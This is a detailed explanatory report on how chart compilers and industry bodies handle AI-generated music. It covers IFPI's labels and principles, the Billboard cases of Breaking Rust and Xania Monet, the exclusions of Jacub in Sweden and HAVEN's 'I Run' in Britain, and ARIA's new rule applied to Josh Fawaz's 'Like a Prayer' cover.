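For a potential hit, the chart place is a second loss. Suppose a song has a generated lead vocal, its chart place is worth B to the artist, and there is a probability p that someone exposes the AI use. If exposure also brings a penalty F, then staying silent is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × B − p × F

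An honest declaration is worth nothing on this scale, because the song loses its place for certain. If exclusion is the only punishment, F is zero, and silence pays unless exposure is certain. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be more than four times the value of the chart place before honesty became the better choice:

F > (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × B = 4B

These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out conscience and reputation. Many artists will declare AI use because it is true. But that makes the chart's problem worse, because the rule then removes honest artists' songs and keeps songs by artists who hide their AI use.

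Artists can also understate their AI use instead of denying it. Someone who declares the song above "AI-assisted" appears open about using AI and may keep the song's place on the chart. LabelGrid's message would list the track as "Partly" whether the artist admitted to a generated lead vocal or only to minor assistance.

ARIA requires a declaration for its charts, and distributors could add penalties, such as removing an artist's music. Anthony doubts that distributors can do this cheaply, because they would need to investigate, gather evidence and handle appeals, and might end up in court. The artist could still move to a competitor. Anthony has an interest in saying so, because his institute offers independent certification as the alternative, but a distributor that earns money from uploads has little reason to investigate them.

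Lawmakers have instead sought to make AI companies mark their output. Providers in the European Union must mark generated content in a machine-readable form, as Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains. In the United States, three senators introduced a bill on 25 June that would require a visible disclosure and a machine-readable record of the system used, according to Youbeat. A chart compiler could use that record to identify which service made a sound, if the record survived mixing and editing.

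### Songwriting

Canfield's objection that the chart rules ignore songwriting applies equally to the "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" labels. He argues that the industry chose to leave songwriting out, since four months before IFPI's announcement Apple already had a composition tag that also covered lyrics.

He also supplies the best reply. A generated performance leaves traces in the audio that a detector can look for, but a generated verse or chord progression leaves none, so no test can tell it from one a person wrote. The industry therefore standardised the part that detectors can check.

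That is a good reason to leave songwriting out of a chart rule, which a chart compiler has to enforce, but a weaker reason to leave it off IFPI's labels, which rely on voluntary declarations. An artist can declare generated lyrics as easily as generated drums, and Spotify already accepts a credit for an AI lyricist.

ASCAP and BMI in the United States and SOCAN in Canada, which collect royalties for songwriters, tell members not to register works made entirely by AI but accept works made partly by AI. A song can therefore qualify for royalties with much less human work than "substantially human made" seems to require of a recording.

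The difference in scope also means that a streaming service could not derive IFPI's labels from a track's overall LabelGrid value alone. LabelGrid asks about AI use in the recording and the composition separately, then gives the track the higher of the two values. If a band performs a song written wholly by AI, the track gets "All", the same value as a song generated from one prompt, though the band's recording needs no AI label under IFPI's definitions. A track with an AI lead vocal over a human composition gets "Partly", though IFPI would call it AI-generated.

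### Doubts and adoption

DIMA (2026), the streaming services' trade association, whose members include Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon and YouTube, responded cautiously on the day of the announcement. It said it looked forward to more accurate data about AI but did not promise that its members would show the labels, and it stressed that they rely on others in the industry to supply the information.

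In remarks quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*, Spotify's Gustav Söderström compared AI with electric guitars and synthesisers. On how much AI to allow, he said, "I do not think it is our decision to make," but he agreed that listeners want to know which tools an artist used. Detailed credits suit that position better than a label that sorts every track into two classes.

Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026) reports that Suno, which major record companies are suing over its training data, supported transparency in general and pointed to its work on watermarks. But Suno said that artists, rights holders, distributors and streaming services should decide together how disclosures appear, rather than AI developers deciding alone.

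No major streaming service had announced plans to adopt the labels by 13 July, and public commitments are still hard to find in late 2026. Apple chose its own wording in August. Deezer and Qobuz tag tracks that their own software identifies. YouTube may not yet read the necessary data, since it lists version 4.3 of the DDEX message as supported and the AI fields were added in 4.3.1. In late November, DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite (ERN)* still listed 4.3.2 as the latest version. LabelGrid uses that version to send "None", "Partly" or "All".

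The definitions have so far had a clearer effect on charts. Since ARIA adopted them in August, artists who want to chart in Australia have had to work out which label fits their recording, whether or not any streaming service displays that label.

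## Breaking Rust, Xania Monet and the Billboard charts

AI acts began to appear on American charts almost every week in autumn 2025, before the industry's two labels existed. The best known were Breaking Rust, whose "Walk My Walk" spent two weeks at number one on a country chart, and Xania Monet, an AI singer whose lyrics come from a poet in Mississippi. Billboard let both acts chart and has still not announced a rule that would keep them out.

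### A number one with about 3,000 sales

Country Digital Song Sales ranks country songs by weekly paid downloads in the United States, excluding streams and radio plays. "Walk My Walk" topped the chart dated 8 November 2025, according to CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025), and stayed there the following week. Taste of Country wrote that a song needed only 3,000 sales to be number one. Particle.news' *AI-Made ‘Walk My Walk’ Holds No. 1 on Billboard’s Country Digital Sales* cites Luminate data putting the figure at roughly 2,500.

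So few sales were enough because most people now stream songs instead of buying them. In June 2021, Walker Hayes's "Fancy Like" sold 10,300 copies in the week it reached number one on the same chart, Radio X reported. By May 2026, a new Miranda Lambert song could enter at No. 13 with 1,000 sales, according to Billboard's *Country Update* (2026). When sales are this low, a discount can lift a song high on the chart. In January 2024, Tim McGraw's 2004 hit "Live Like You Were Dying" returned at No. 3 with 3,000 sales, which Billboard's *Country Update* (2024) partly credited to a 69-cent price on iTunes. The song's sales had risen by 1,547%, so it had sold only about 180 copies the week before.

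The Hot 100 is much harder to enter, because it ranks songs of every genre by streams, radio audience and sales. Hot Country Songs uses the same three measures for country music alone. When Taylor Swift topped that chart in June 2026, her song had 27.2 million streams, a radio audience of 46.7 million and 87,000 sales in one week, according to another issue of Billboard's *Country Update* (2026). "Walk My Walk" reached its own number one with about 3% of those sales. Good Morning America's *What to know about the AI-generated country song* (2025) reported that the song had drawn just over 3 million Spotify streams in a little less than a month. Spotify's public counts include streams from all over the world.

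FOX 2 Detroit's *Walk My Walk* (2025) called the song the most-downloaded country song in the United States. That was true for the week, but it is weak evidence of how popular the song was. Josh Antonuccio, a music industry scholar at Ohio University, was more careful in *Your new favorite band may be AI* (Semancik, 2025). He thought the number one was less remarkable than a place on the Hot 100, but still an important sign that AI music was attracting money and attention.

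A number one this small is also cheap to fake. At $1.29, a common iTunes price, 3,000 copies cost $3,870, and Taste of Country remarked that anyone with a small line of credit could manage it. There is no public evidence that Breaking Rust's maker did this. The act had about 2.3 million monthly listeners on Spotify, so sales to about one in every 800 of them would have been enough to reach number one.

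### Who made Breaking Rust

Spotify lists Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor in the credits for "Walk My Walk", while FOX 2 Detroit found the songwriter listed as "Defbeatsai". Taylor is also linked to the act Cain Walker, whose "Don't Tread on Me" was at No. 3 in Breaking Rust's second week at the top. That week, AI-assisted acts held about a third of the chart's top ten, according to TechRound.

Breaking Rust's creator has never come forward. Spotify listed the act as a verified artist without a biography, according to PYMNTS, and the act's profiles did not mention AI. Particle.news reported that detectors cited by the news agency AFP gave a 60% to 90% probability that the track was AI-generated. It remains unclear which AI service Taylor used, who wrote the words, and whether a person performed any part of the recording.

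### What Telisha Jones contributed

Much more is known about Xania Monet because her creator, Telisha "Nikki" Jones, gives interviews. Jones, who was 31 at the time, has written poems since she was 24. AfroTech reported that she told CBS "How Was I Supposed to Know" came from losing her father when she was eight. In Business Report (2025), she says the lyrics are "a hundred percent me".

According to Stereogum, Jones turns a poem into a recording by pasting the text into Suno and choosing prompts for the style. If she doesn't like the result, she generates another, sometimes many times. She therefore writes the words and chooses the style and the final version, while Suno supplies the voice, the accompaniment and apparently the melody. *AI Artists Just Crashed the Billboard Charts* adds that some other people helped create the songs but doesn't explain how. Their help could matter under the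 July principles, because replacing a generated guitar with a real one, for example, would make the recording more human.

Monet's songs first reached Billboard's charts in September 2025. "Let Go, Let God" entered Hot Gospel Songs at No. 21, and another single topped R&B Digital Song Sales, a download chart like the one Breaking Rust led. Fifteen reporting stations were playing "How Was I Supposed to Know" in the week of 17 to 23 October, and a 28% rise in airplay put it at No. 30 on Adult R&B Airplay, according to AllHipHop's *AI Artist Xania Monet Makes Billboard History*. Billboard called Monet the first known AI artist to appear on one of its radio charts.

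That chart measures what stations choose to play, so the programmers at 15 stations strongly influenced her position. But Monet also had a substantial audience, with 44.4 million US streams of her catalogue by November, according to Billboard figures that TechRound cites.

### The record deal

Jones signed with Hallwood Media, led by Neil Jacobson, a former president of Geffen Records. Reports differ on the contract's value. The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media* puts it at $3 million. AfroTech reports that bidding reached $3 million, and France, in *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut*, describes the contract only as "multimillion-dollar". The safest reading is that Hallwood agreed to pay several million dollars, somebody offered $3 million during the bidding, and the final sum is not public.

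Whatever the exact price, Hallwood was paying for future growth. Monet's songs had earned $52,000 in just over two months. At that rate, about $300,000 a year, $3 million would equal roughly ten years of income.

The Decoder reports that the major labels' subsidiaries made Monet no offers because their parent companies were suing Suno. The labels were already avoiding Monet over Suno's legal status ten months before they asked chart compilers to do the same.

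### Both acts under the July principles

No compiler applied the July principles to these songs in 2025. If one had, the results would probably have looked like this:

| Condition | Breaking Rust | Xania Monet |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised and lawful service | Unknown, because the service is unknown | Fails if "authorised" means licensed by the music industry, since the majors were suing Suno |
| Substantially human made | Probably fails, though a person has the songwriting credit | Probably fails, since Suno made the vocals and the music |
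| No manipulation concerns | No public evidence of any, but a few thousand purchases were enough | No public evidence of any |
| Copyright and personality rights | Unknown, including whether the voice imitates a real singer | Unsettled, and partly dependent on the lawsuits against Suno |
| The service's own terms | Unknown | Unknown, because it depends on Jones's plan with Suno |
| Disclosure to listeners | Fails if AI made the track, since the profiles did not mention it | Unclear, since Jones was open in interviews but the condition concerns what streaming services display |

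One failure is enough to exclude a recording, so neither act would be likely to keep its place, but the evidence against them is very different. Everything in the Breaking Rust column depends on establishing that AI made the track. Taken at face value, a detector's probability of 60% means there is a 40% chance that it is wrong. A compiler could add the missing biography and the press reports and conclude that it had "reason to believe", which is a low threshold, but it would still be acting on inference.

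A chart compiler would not need a detector to exclude Xania Monet, because Jones named the service she used and demonstrated her method on national television. Breaking Rust's maker is anonymous, so the compiler would have to guess how those tracks were made.

### A human lyricist with an AI voice

Monet's songs also do not meet the industry's definition of "AI-assisted", even if Jones wrote every word. That label requires people to have performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments, and Suno generated both, so her recordings are "AI-generated". Australia's rules also require a human lead vocal, and RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion under them about songs with human lyrics but generated vocals and backing.

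If Jones hired a singer to replace Monet's voice, the recording would still fail under the definition because Suno would still have generated the instruments. If she hired a singer and a band to perform the same song, the new recording might not need an AI label, even if they copied Suno's melody note for note. If she had asked a chatbot for the lyrics instead of writing about her father, the label on the original recording would not change. The definition doesn't consider who wrote the lyrics, an omission that the guest article in Hypebot complained about and that disadvantages songwriters like Jones.

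The industry can reasonably answer that charts have always ranked recordings rather than songwriting. Jones calls Monet "an extension of me", but under the definition no person performs as Monet. A supporter quoted in Business Report sees the technology's benefit as letting in people who had no traditional path into the industry. Jones could hardly have paid for a band and a studio for every poem. But the rule would only deny her songs a chart place beside recordings that people sang and played.

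### How Billboard identified AI acts

Billboard reported on these acts as news while continuing to rank them. By early November 2025 it had counted at least six songs on its charts by AI artists or made with help from generative AI. *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* (Moderelli, 2025) cites Billboard's warning that the number "could be higher" because such acts had become hard to tell from human ones. Within days the count was at least seven. An AI or AI-assisted artist had appeared on a Billboard chart for four consecutive weeks, according to Tangermann's *Billboard Says at Least One AI-Generated “Artist” Is Charting Every Week Now*, and TechRound later put the run at six weeks.

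Billboard has used Deezer's detector to decide which chart songs were AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*. Even a perfectly accurate detector would address only part of the July principles. It analyses the audio, so it can't establish whether Jones wrote the words or had the right to release the song under Suno's terms.

Billboard's counts also combined AI artists with artists who had some help from AI. That was good enough for a news story about a trend, but a chart rule has to separate the two groups because artists who had some help from AI may stay on the charts.

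### Luminate's flags

On 25 August 2026 Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data, announced that it could flag AI-generated songs and artists in CONNECT, the database its customers use. According to Luminate (2026), its own system first searches for artists and songs that are likely to be AI-made, and audio-matching technology then confirms that they are before Luminate applies a label.

Luminate can tag a song "AI Generated", which means AI created the whole track. It can tag an artist "AI" or "Human", but uses "Human" only for artists it has checked individually. Artists and record labels will be able to dispute a wrong tag. By August, Luminate had identified thousands of items, but customers could not yet see the tags, which it promised to release later in the year.

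Luminate illustrated the announcement with Monet's "How Was I Supposed to Know", marked "AI Generated", which Luminate defines as entirely AI-created. The song's lyrics were written by a human, so Luminate too is judging the recording and ignoring the writing.

Luminate's flags have two gaps as a basis for a chart rule. First, Luminate has not checked its whole database, and Music Business Worldwide reports that it starts with artists and songs from 2023 or later that have high streaming activity. That would probably catch "Walk My Walk", which had millions of streams, but it might miss a song with few streams that sells 1,000 downloads, which can be enough to reach a sales chart. Second, Luminate's label may not apply to a record with a generated lead vocal and human musicians, because that record is "AI-generated" under the industry's standard but not fully AI-created.

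Luminate hopes to get more detailed data from streaming services and AI companies. Streaming services would pass on their own AI labels, and AI companies would report songs as users generate them, which could also show which AI service made a track. Luminate says early in its press release that it is "collaborating" with both groups, but later says it is only "in discussion" with the AI companies. It does not yet take in the streaming services' labels either, according to the accompanying FAQ.

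### Billboard's answer to the July proposal

Billboard has neither accepted nor rejected the six conditions publicly. Its clearest statement came on the day of Luminate's announcement, when it committed to identifying which songs on its charts and in its articles use AI. Jason Lipshutz, its co-chief content officer, said it would work with "all industry parties" to make well-informed decisions. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that Billboard had promised to identify and label songs but had not set a rule about which ones may chart. Luminate also did not say whether its flags would affect eligibility. No later announcement seems to have changed this.

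The proposal's backers may see the August statement as a first step, since Billboard could not enforce a rule without knowing which songs it covered. But labelling can also be an alternative to exclusion. A chart that marks a song as AI-made still shows what people bought and played, and readers can decide for themselves whether the label matters.

Others have pressed Billboard to go further. In a Bloomberg opinion column in May, Berry (2026) suggested a separate chart for AI music and argued that Billboard should not hesitate to exclude it from the others, since it has refused entries before. Billboard kept one song with disputed AI vocals, HAVEN's "I Run", off the Hot 100 in November 2025. But according to the statement DJROBBLOG reproduces, the reason was a legal dispute, so the decision set no precedent for AI songs that are not in one.

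### A chart that IFPI does not control

Every chart place described here was on an American chart, so Breaking Rust would still have had its Billboard number one, and Monet would still have made her radio debut, even if all the programmes on IFPI's two lists had applied the July principles in 2025. Both could also have advertised these successes in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, whose own charts would have excluded both acts.

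The record companies cannot order Billboard to change this, and YouTube's experience suggests that outside pressure works slowly. YouTube wanted free streams to count as much as paid ones, and when Billboard would not agree, it announced that it would stop supplying data after 16 January 2026. Billboard later narrowed the difference without removing it, and YouTube's plays will return to the charts in January 2027. The labels cannot make a similar threat, because shops and streaming services report most of the data. They do have other influence, because Billboard depends on access to their artists and sells advertising aimed at music executives.

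Billboard also has a practical reason to be wary of the full text. In December, Billboard's *Country Update* (2025) called Breaking Rust and Cain Walker "fictional artists" and reported that their success had alarmed Nashville, but it also reported that the city's songwriters widely use Suno themselves. An informal code allowed AI for demos, the rough recordings that writers use to sell a song, but not for commercial releases. Adam Wheeler, a songwriter for more than two decades, had Suno make the backing for one demo, and an artist reserved the song. If an artist records such a song with a human band, a strict reading of the July principles could still exclude the record because its demo used Suno. That would put ordinary country hits in doubt along with Breaking Rust.

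## Two songs kept off European charts before the plan: Jacub in Sweden and HAVEN in Britain

Within three months of Breaking Rust's number one, chart compilers in Britain and Sweden each kept out a song made with AI. Both songs had far more listeners than "Walk My Walk", enough to rank high on a main national singles chart. Neither compiler had the July principles to work from. IFPI Sweden, the country's record industry body, applied a rule about how much of a song AI had made. In Britain, the Official Charts Company applied a policy on infringement that could also have excluded a song made without AI.

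### How a journalist traced Jacub

"Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine") is a folk-pop song about lost love, sung over finger-picked acoustic guitar. It appeared on Spotify in November 2025 under the artist name Jacub, according to Skiddle's *Swedish hit song revealed as AI creation and blocked from charts* (2026). By mid-January it was No. 1 on Spotify's Swedish Top 50, ahead of Zara Larsson and Olivia Dean, and had reached No. 14 in Norway. Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts* reported more than 6.3 million plays for the song and over 935,800 monthly listeners for Jacub, mostly in Sweden.

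Journalists looking for the singer found no tour dates, no media appearances and little or no social media presence, though a new act may have none of these. Emanuel Karlsten, an investigative journalist, looked the song up with Stim, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters. Its records listed five authors. Four had connections to Stellar, a music publisher in Copenhagen: the co-founders Morten Winther and Ryan Peterson, an intern, Malthe Carlsen, and Niklas Engvall, a Swedish graphic artist who publishes AI-generated illustrations. The fifth was Jacob Berg, whose first name inspired the singer's.

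The same records led Karlsten to Ingrid Eikeland, another singer who is probably not a real person. Her song "Søsken" came out in October 2025, and much the same team had registered it. Karlsten thought it was a test of the Norwegian market, as Jacub was of the Swedish one. The song drew only about 102,300 streams.

MyJoyOnline's *Song banned from Swedish charts for being AI creation* (2026), which carries a BBC report, notes that two of the people behind the song work in Stellar's AI department. This is weak evidence of how the music was made, because by Karlsten's account that department handles visuals. A royalty registration doesn't show how it was made either, since it doesn't list software. The best evidence came from Stellar, which confirmed in a long email to Karlsten that it had used AI music tools and disputed only how much they had contributed.

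### "Mainly AI-generated"

IFPI Sweden, which compiles the official chart, Sverigetopplistan, left the song out. Its chief executive, Ludvig Werner, said that a song that is "mainly AI-generated" does "not have the right to be on the top list". A spokesperson added that the song did not qualify "under the current rules", which suggests that the rule predated the song. In the statements that Music Business Worldwide quotes, neither of them explained how IFPI Sweden measures "mainly" or what it had examined before deciding.

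Stellar replied that it was not "an anonymous tech company" that had just pressed a button. It said its team of experienced songwriters and producers had spent many late nights on the music and kept full creative control, using AI tools only as "assisting instruments". It argued that almost anyone can generate a song that nobody plays, but that making several that people return to takes skill, and said it had done this without paid advertising. It also claimed to have found nearly 100 songs by others trying to copy its approach.

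The argument about the audience is fair if a chart only measures popularity, though a few weeks of streams can't demonstrate the "long-term artistic value" that Stellar claimed for the song. The argument is irrelevant under Werner's rule, which concerns only how a song was made.

The argument about human work is harder to dismiss. It defends the production as well as the writing, since it mentions "assisting instruments", although Interspace Music's *IFPI AI Chart Rules Leave Songwriting and Composition Out of Scope* describes it as leaving the recording undefended. But Stellar did not say that a person sang the lead, and Villpress' *Sweden Bans AI-Generated Hit From Official Music Charts Despite 5 Million Streams*, a less established source, reports that AI supplied the voice and some of the other musical elements. If so, the dispute is about how much the voice should count. The record could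 be called mostly human if measured by hours of work, but mostly AI if measured by what listeners hear. Under the industry's later labels, the lead vocal alone would determine how the record is classified.

Werner's use of the word "song" looks odd given Stim's position. Stim accepts only works created by human beings, and whoever registers one certifies that the people listed created it. Five people had therefore formally declared that they wrote a song which IFPI Sweden considered mainly AI-generated. Their declaration and IFPI Sweden's judgment can both be right if Stim's entry covers the words and melody and IFPI Sweden was judging the recording, though the entry is only a declaration by the people who stand to collect the royalties.

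Stellar was also accused of using prompts that referred to Albin Lee Meldau, a Swedish singer with over a million listeners on Spotify. It said nobody had mentioned him in the prompts or used him as reference material. IFPI Sweden didn't need to settle the dispute, because its rule excluded the song whether or not the voice resembled anyone's. The British case, two months earlier, had been based entirely on a resemblance.

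### Whose voice was on "I Run"

HAVEN is the English producer Harrison Walker, who made "I Run", a dance track in the style of UK garage, with Jacob Donaghue, known as Waypoint. The vocal is Walker's own, altered with AI to sound like a woman's, according to *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* (Townsend, 2025). The song went viral on TikTok in October 2025, and by the start of December people had used it in about 503,000 videos with a total of 1.95 billion views.

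The makers used Suno and say they simply prompted it for "soulful vocal samples", according to the BBC report *Jorja Smith's record label hits out at 'AI clone' song*. Many listeners thought they were hearing Jorja Smith, a British singer with two Brit Awards. According to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025), Smith posted a video saying that the song was not hers and added "it's not meeeee" in the comments. Her denial led people to suspect that the vocals were an AI copy of her voice.

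HAVEN insisted in a statement quoted by Complex that the artists were "real and human", and the duo said they had not referred to Smith's voice when they transformed Walker's. But Walker had promoted the song with the hashtag #jorjasmith, according to the Wikipedia article *I Run*. The hashtag doesn't show how he made the vocal, but it suggests that he knew about the resemblance and was content to profit from it, as Smith's label, FAMM, accused the duo and their record companies of doing.

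NME reported that FAMM also alleged the AI had been trained on Smith's recordings. This is possible but unproven, because Suno has admitted training on copyrighted music, which it defends as lawful, but nobody outside the company knows whether Smith's was included. Synnistry's blog post *The Mess Behind HAVEN’s I Run* concluded that neither side could prove its main claim. Walker could have helped his case by releasing his unaltered vocal, if he had kept it, to show who sang, but this would not have shown what Suno was trained on.

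### Suspended from the British chart

"I Run" entered the British singles chart dated 7 November at No. 56, according to Songfacts' *I Run*, and it then reached the Top 10 in midweek figures. In the United States it drew about 290,000 streams in the four days to 3 November and more than 3.5 million in the four days to 10 November.

As the song was climbing, The Orchard, a Sony company that handles Smith's music, sent several takedown requests, which are formal demands that a service remove a recording for infringing someone's rights. The RIAA also sent several, as did IFPI, according to Synnistry. They argued that the song misrepresented another artist and therefore violated copyright. Around 14 November, it disappeared from TikTok and the streaming services.

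The Official Charts Company suspended "I Run" and published the next chart without it. In a statement quoted by The Music, the company said its policy was to leave out any repertoire "believed to potentially be infringing", and that it understood streaming services were acting on the takedown notices. It did not give the use of AI as a reason. The Fader and Townsend both write that the notices stopped the song from entering the British chart, but the reported position of No. 56 and the suspension itself suggest that it had already charted. Billboard kept the song off the Hot 100 over the same dispute, citing "dozens" of notices.

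The British policy requires no more evidence than the "reason to believe" standard in the July principles. It requires only a belief that a recording might infringe, and here the compiler said it based that belief on complaints from other companies. No court had ruled. The policy has a practical justification, because the compiler would otherwise have given a Top 10 place to a record that services were deleting that same day. But most of that week's plays had already happened, and the suspension removed them from the ranking.

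The notices also had a weaker legal basis than their effect suggests. Copyright in a recording does not stop another person from sounding like the singer, and English law has no general right in a voice. If Suno's output contained no part of a Smith recording, her best complaint was probably that the duo had misled the public about who was singing. The Official Charts Company did not have to settle these questions. An unknown singer with the same complaint would have found it much harder to get the song removed, because she would have had no Sony company or national trade body sending notices for her.

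### The version with Kaitlin Aragon

HAVEN re-recorded the track with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon. Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties* reported that this version entered the UK Top 40 within weeks of the suspension. The compiler evidently objected only to the earlier recording, not to the words, the tune or HAVEN, and replacing the disputed voice gave it a new recording to judge.

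FAMM objected to the version with the new voice as well. MusicRadar's *This isn't just about Jorja* quotes FAMM's statement that "both versions of the track infringe on Jorja's rights" and take unfair advantage of the songwriters she works with. FAMM wanted a share of the royalties. A claim on behalf of songwriters concerns the composition, which stays the same when the singer changes. If FAMM could show that the tune derived from Smith's catalogue, Aragon's version would infringe as much as Walker's. FAMM has not publicly identified a melody or lyric that "I Run" copies, and a general resemblance of style is not normally enough to infringe copyright. In early December the new version was still on TikTok and the streaming services.

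With a new singer, Aragon's version still benefited from the audience that the first version had built, partly through the confusion over Smith. An artist could do this deliberately by using a generated voice until a song is famous and then hiring a person to sing it for the charts. The British policy would not prevent that, and the July principles might not either, unless a chart compiler interprets "developed" with AI broadly enough to cover a song's earlier versions. ARIA has since written a rule on re-recorded versions for Australia.

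Stellar could try the same thing in Sweden. If a singer and a guitarist recorded "Jag vet, du är inte min" from start to finish, it would be hard to call the result mainly AI-generated, unless Werner meant the composition when he said "song".

### Each song in the other country

Either song might have charted if it had been a hit in the other's country. In Sweden, the original "I Run" would have had a reasonable case under Werner's rule, because its makers say Walker sang it and AI only changed the sound of his voice. In Britain, Jacub could have charted as long as nobody sent takedown notices, so the rumour about Meldau would have mattered only if his representatives had acted on it.

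The July principles combine the two grounds. Jacub would probably fail the requirement that a recording be "substantially human made". "I Run" falls mainly under the requirement to comply with the law, which expressly includes personality rights. Its converted voice would make it hard to judge under the human-made test. Suno's legal status could also have excluded the song, regardless of whether it sounds like Jorja Smith.

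Both compilers acted on information gathered by others. Sweden's case depended on a reporter, a searchable register and authors who had listed their real names in it. If the five had used a company name or a pseudonym, as Breaking Rust's maker did, Karlsten might have had only the missing tour dates as evidence. In Britain, the information came from companies with a financial interest in the outcome. They had good reason to investigate a voice that resembled their own artist's, but would have had much less reason to investigate Jacub.

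### The rules since July 2026

In July, IFPI was still working to extend that month's principles to Sweden and Finland. Sweden does not appear to have announced a new rule since then. Villpress wrote that IFPI Sweden might review its rule, but the fuller accounts of the case do not mention a review. *Tekoälyllä tehtyä musiikkia ei enää hyväksytä virallisille listoille Suomessa* (Pyyny, 2026) reported on 30 August that the Finnish record industry's association had decided to stop accepting AI-created music on the official singles and albums charts.

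If Werner's rule still stands as he gave it in January, adopting the July text would add five conditions and probably tighten the one his rule already covers. A record that is 40% AI-made by some agreed measure is not "mainly" AI-generated, so it could chart in Sweden under his rule. The July text's phrase "substantially human made" could be read to allow or exclude it. Bandcamp, a music shop popular with independent artists, prohibits music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI and would presumably reject the record.

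The Official Charts Company has no published rule on AI that is easy to find. Its *Chart Rules*, the general guidance for labels, did not mention AI as of September 2025, shortly before "I Run" became a hit. In January 2026, MusicRadar's *It does not have the right to be on the top list* noted that the company had not yet had to take a definite position on AI. The company had suspended "I Run" two months earlier, but its stated reason was infringement. The detailed singles rules may be more specific, but judging by the company's public statements, a song made entirely by AI could enter the British chart if it sold and streamed well enough and no rights holder complained.

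## Australia's "Like a Prayer" cover and the first detailed chart rule

Unlike the Official Charts Company, ARIA now has a detailed public rule on AI. It wrote the rule while a record with AI-made vocals and drums was on its charts. The record is a house version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" by Josh Fawaz, a DJ and producer from the Gold Coast in Queensland. ARIA announced the rule on 25 August 2026, three days before publishing the first chart under it. ARIA explains much more than IFPI did about what artists may do and how they can contest a decision. However, it is still not certain that the rule excludes Fawaz's record.

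### Which charts the cover reached

The cover did best on radio. It spent four weeks at number one on the national airplay chart and had passed 38 million Spotify streams by mid-July, according to Lochrie (2026) in *Australian DJ Adds AI Credits to Top Charting Song After Backlash*. Fawaz was the only Australian in the top 20 when the cover reached number one on the Radio Monitor Hot 100, according to a chart update in The Music's *'It's All Faintly Ridiculous': Pond Wade Through Dissatisfaction For Hope On 'Terrestrials'*.

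ARIA does not compile the airplay chart, and its own singles charts count sales and streams but not radio plays. The cover's record on the different charts looks like this:

| Chart | What it ranks | Record |
|---|---|---|
| National airplay chart | Radio plays, artists from any country | No. 1 for four weeks |
| ARIA Australian Artist Singles | Sales and streams, Australian acts only | Peak of No. 2 in May; No. 4 on 24 August, its 16th week |
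| ARIA Australian Artist Dance Singles | The same, for dance music | No. 1 in mid-July |
| ARIA Australian Artist Albums | Albums by Australian acts | Top 20 in July, for the album that includes the cover |

None of these positions is on ARIA's main Singles Chart, which ranks Australian and international songs together. Press reports often blur the difference. Associated Press' *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* names the right chart for the No. 2 peak but also says the song spent 16 weeks "in the Australian top 20", which readers could easily take to mean the country's 20 biggest songs. Waworuntu (2026), in *AI Madonna rework was #1 on Australian radio charts*, puts the cover at No. 4 on both the Australian dance chart and the Australian singles chart, whereas Lochrie has it at No. 1 on the dance chart that month. Dates for the airplay chart also conflict.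 Colquhoun (2026), in *Madonna rework accused of using AI hits number one*, wrote on 10 July that the song had reached the top "this week", but it would have had to get there in June to have spent four weeks at the top by 17 July.

The song rose one place on the Australian Artist Singles chart dated 24 August, the last before the rule came in (ARIA, 2026).

The cover's radio success may be partly due to regulation. Australian commercial stations have to play a quota of Australian music, and a cover by a Gold Coast producer counts towards it. A week after the AI use became official, Green (2026) reported in *Australian Commercial Radio On AI Music* that the song made up a quarter of daytime plays of Australian music on key stations. He questioned whether the broadcasting regulator, ACMA, could still maintain that the quota had no loopholes worth closing.

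### Fawaz's account of the AI

Mitch Thomas, an Australian producer who performs as Needs No Sleep, had been questioning Fawaz's methods since May. He pointed to odd artefacts in the audio and a frequency cut-off around 20,000 hertz, which he considered typical of Suno. The cut-off is weak evidence by itself, because it is near the upper limit of human hearing and ordinary audio compression can also produce one. Fawaz replied on Instagram on 23 June, "I use AI as a tool, it's not that deep," and told Thomas to "just be better".

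Fawaz became more specific about his use of AI after the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, investigated the song. A Spotify executive told the ABC that the company was urging artists to declare their AI use, and Fawaz then added credits for AI vocals and AI drums. A week later he posted a video of his method, which *Josh Fawaz's Suno Workflow Reignites Debate Over AI in Hitmaking* (Kennedy, 2026) describes. He sings into a microphone, terribly by his own admission, and feeds the recording into Suno. Suno returns a polished R&B vocal with a different tone, better phrasing and an American accent. Kennedy concludes that Suno used his performance as raw material for a new one rather than tuning it.

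The video may have been partly a joke, and its caption refers only to "some vocals to my songs", so it doesn't establish that Fawaz made the vocal on "Like a Prayer" this way. How ARIA's rule applies to the record could depend on whether he did.

### Clause 7.9

On 3 August, ARIA was still "working through" what a change to the charts could look like (Jenke, 2026, *Banning AI From The Charts?*). The resulting rule is clause 7.9 of the ARIA Charts Code of Practice, in the edition dated 24 August.

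Under the clause, ARIA will refuse or remove a title if it "reasonably considers" that the title's creation, distribution or consumption "may breach any law or undermine the reputation, integrity or accuracy" of the charts. This resembles IFPI's "reason to believe", but it specifies that ARIA makes the judgment, and "reasonably" means that ARIA should be able to defend it. The threshold is still low, because a possible breach of the law is enough and "reputation" could cover almost any record that embarrasses the industry.

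The clause then lists four kinds of title that ARIA may exclude:

- those with manipulated, artificially inflated or unverifiable sales or streams
- those that are "not substantially human created", including any for which AI generated "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements"
- those that do not comply with industry or legally required standards for labelling AI
- those that do not comply with the law, including copyright and related rights

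The list is not exhaustive, because ARIA introduces it with the words "without limitation". ARIA can still apply the general test to a record that fits none of the four descriptions.

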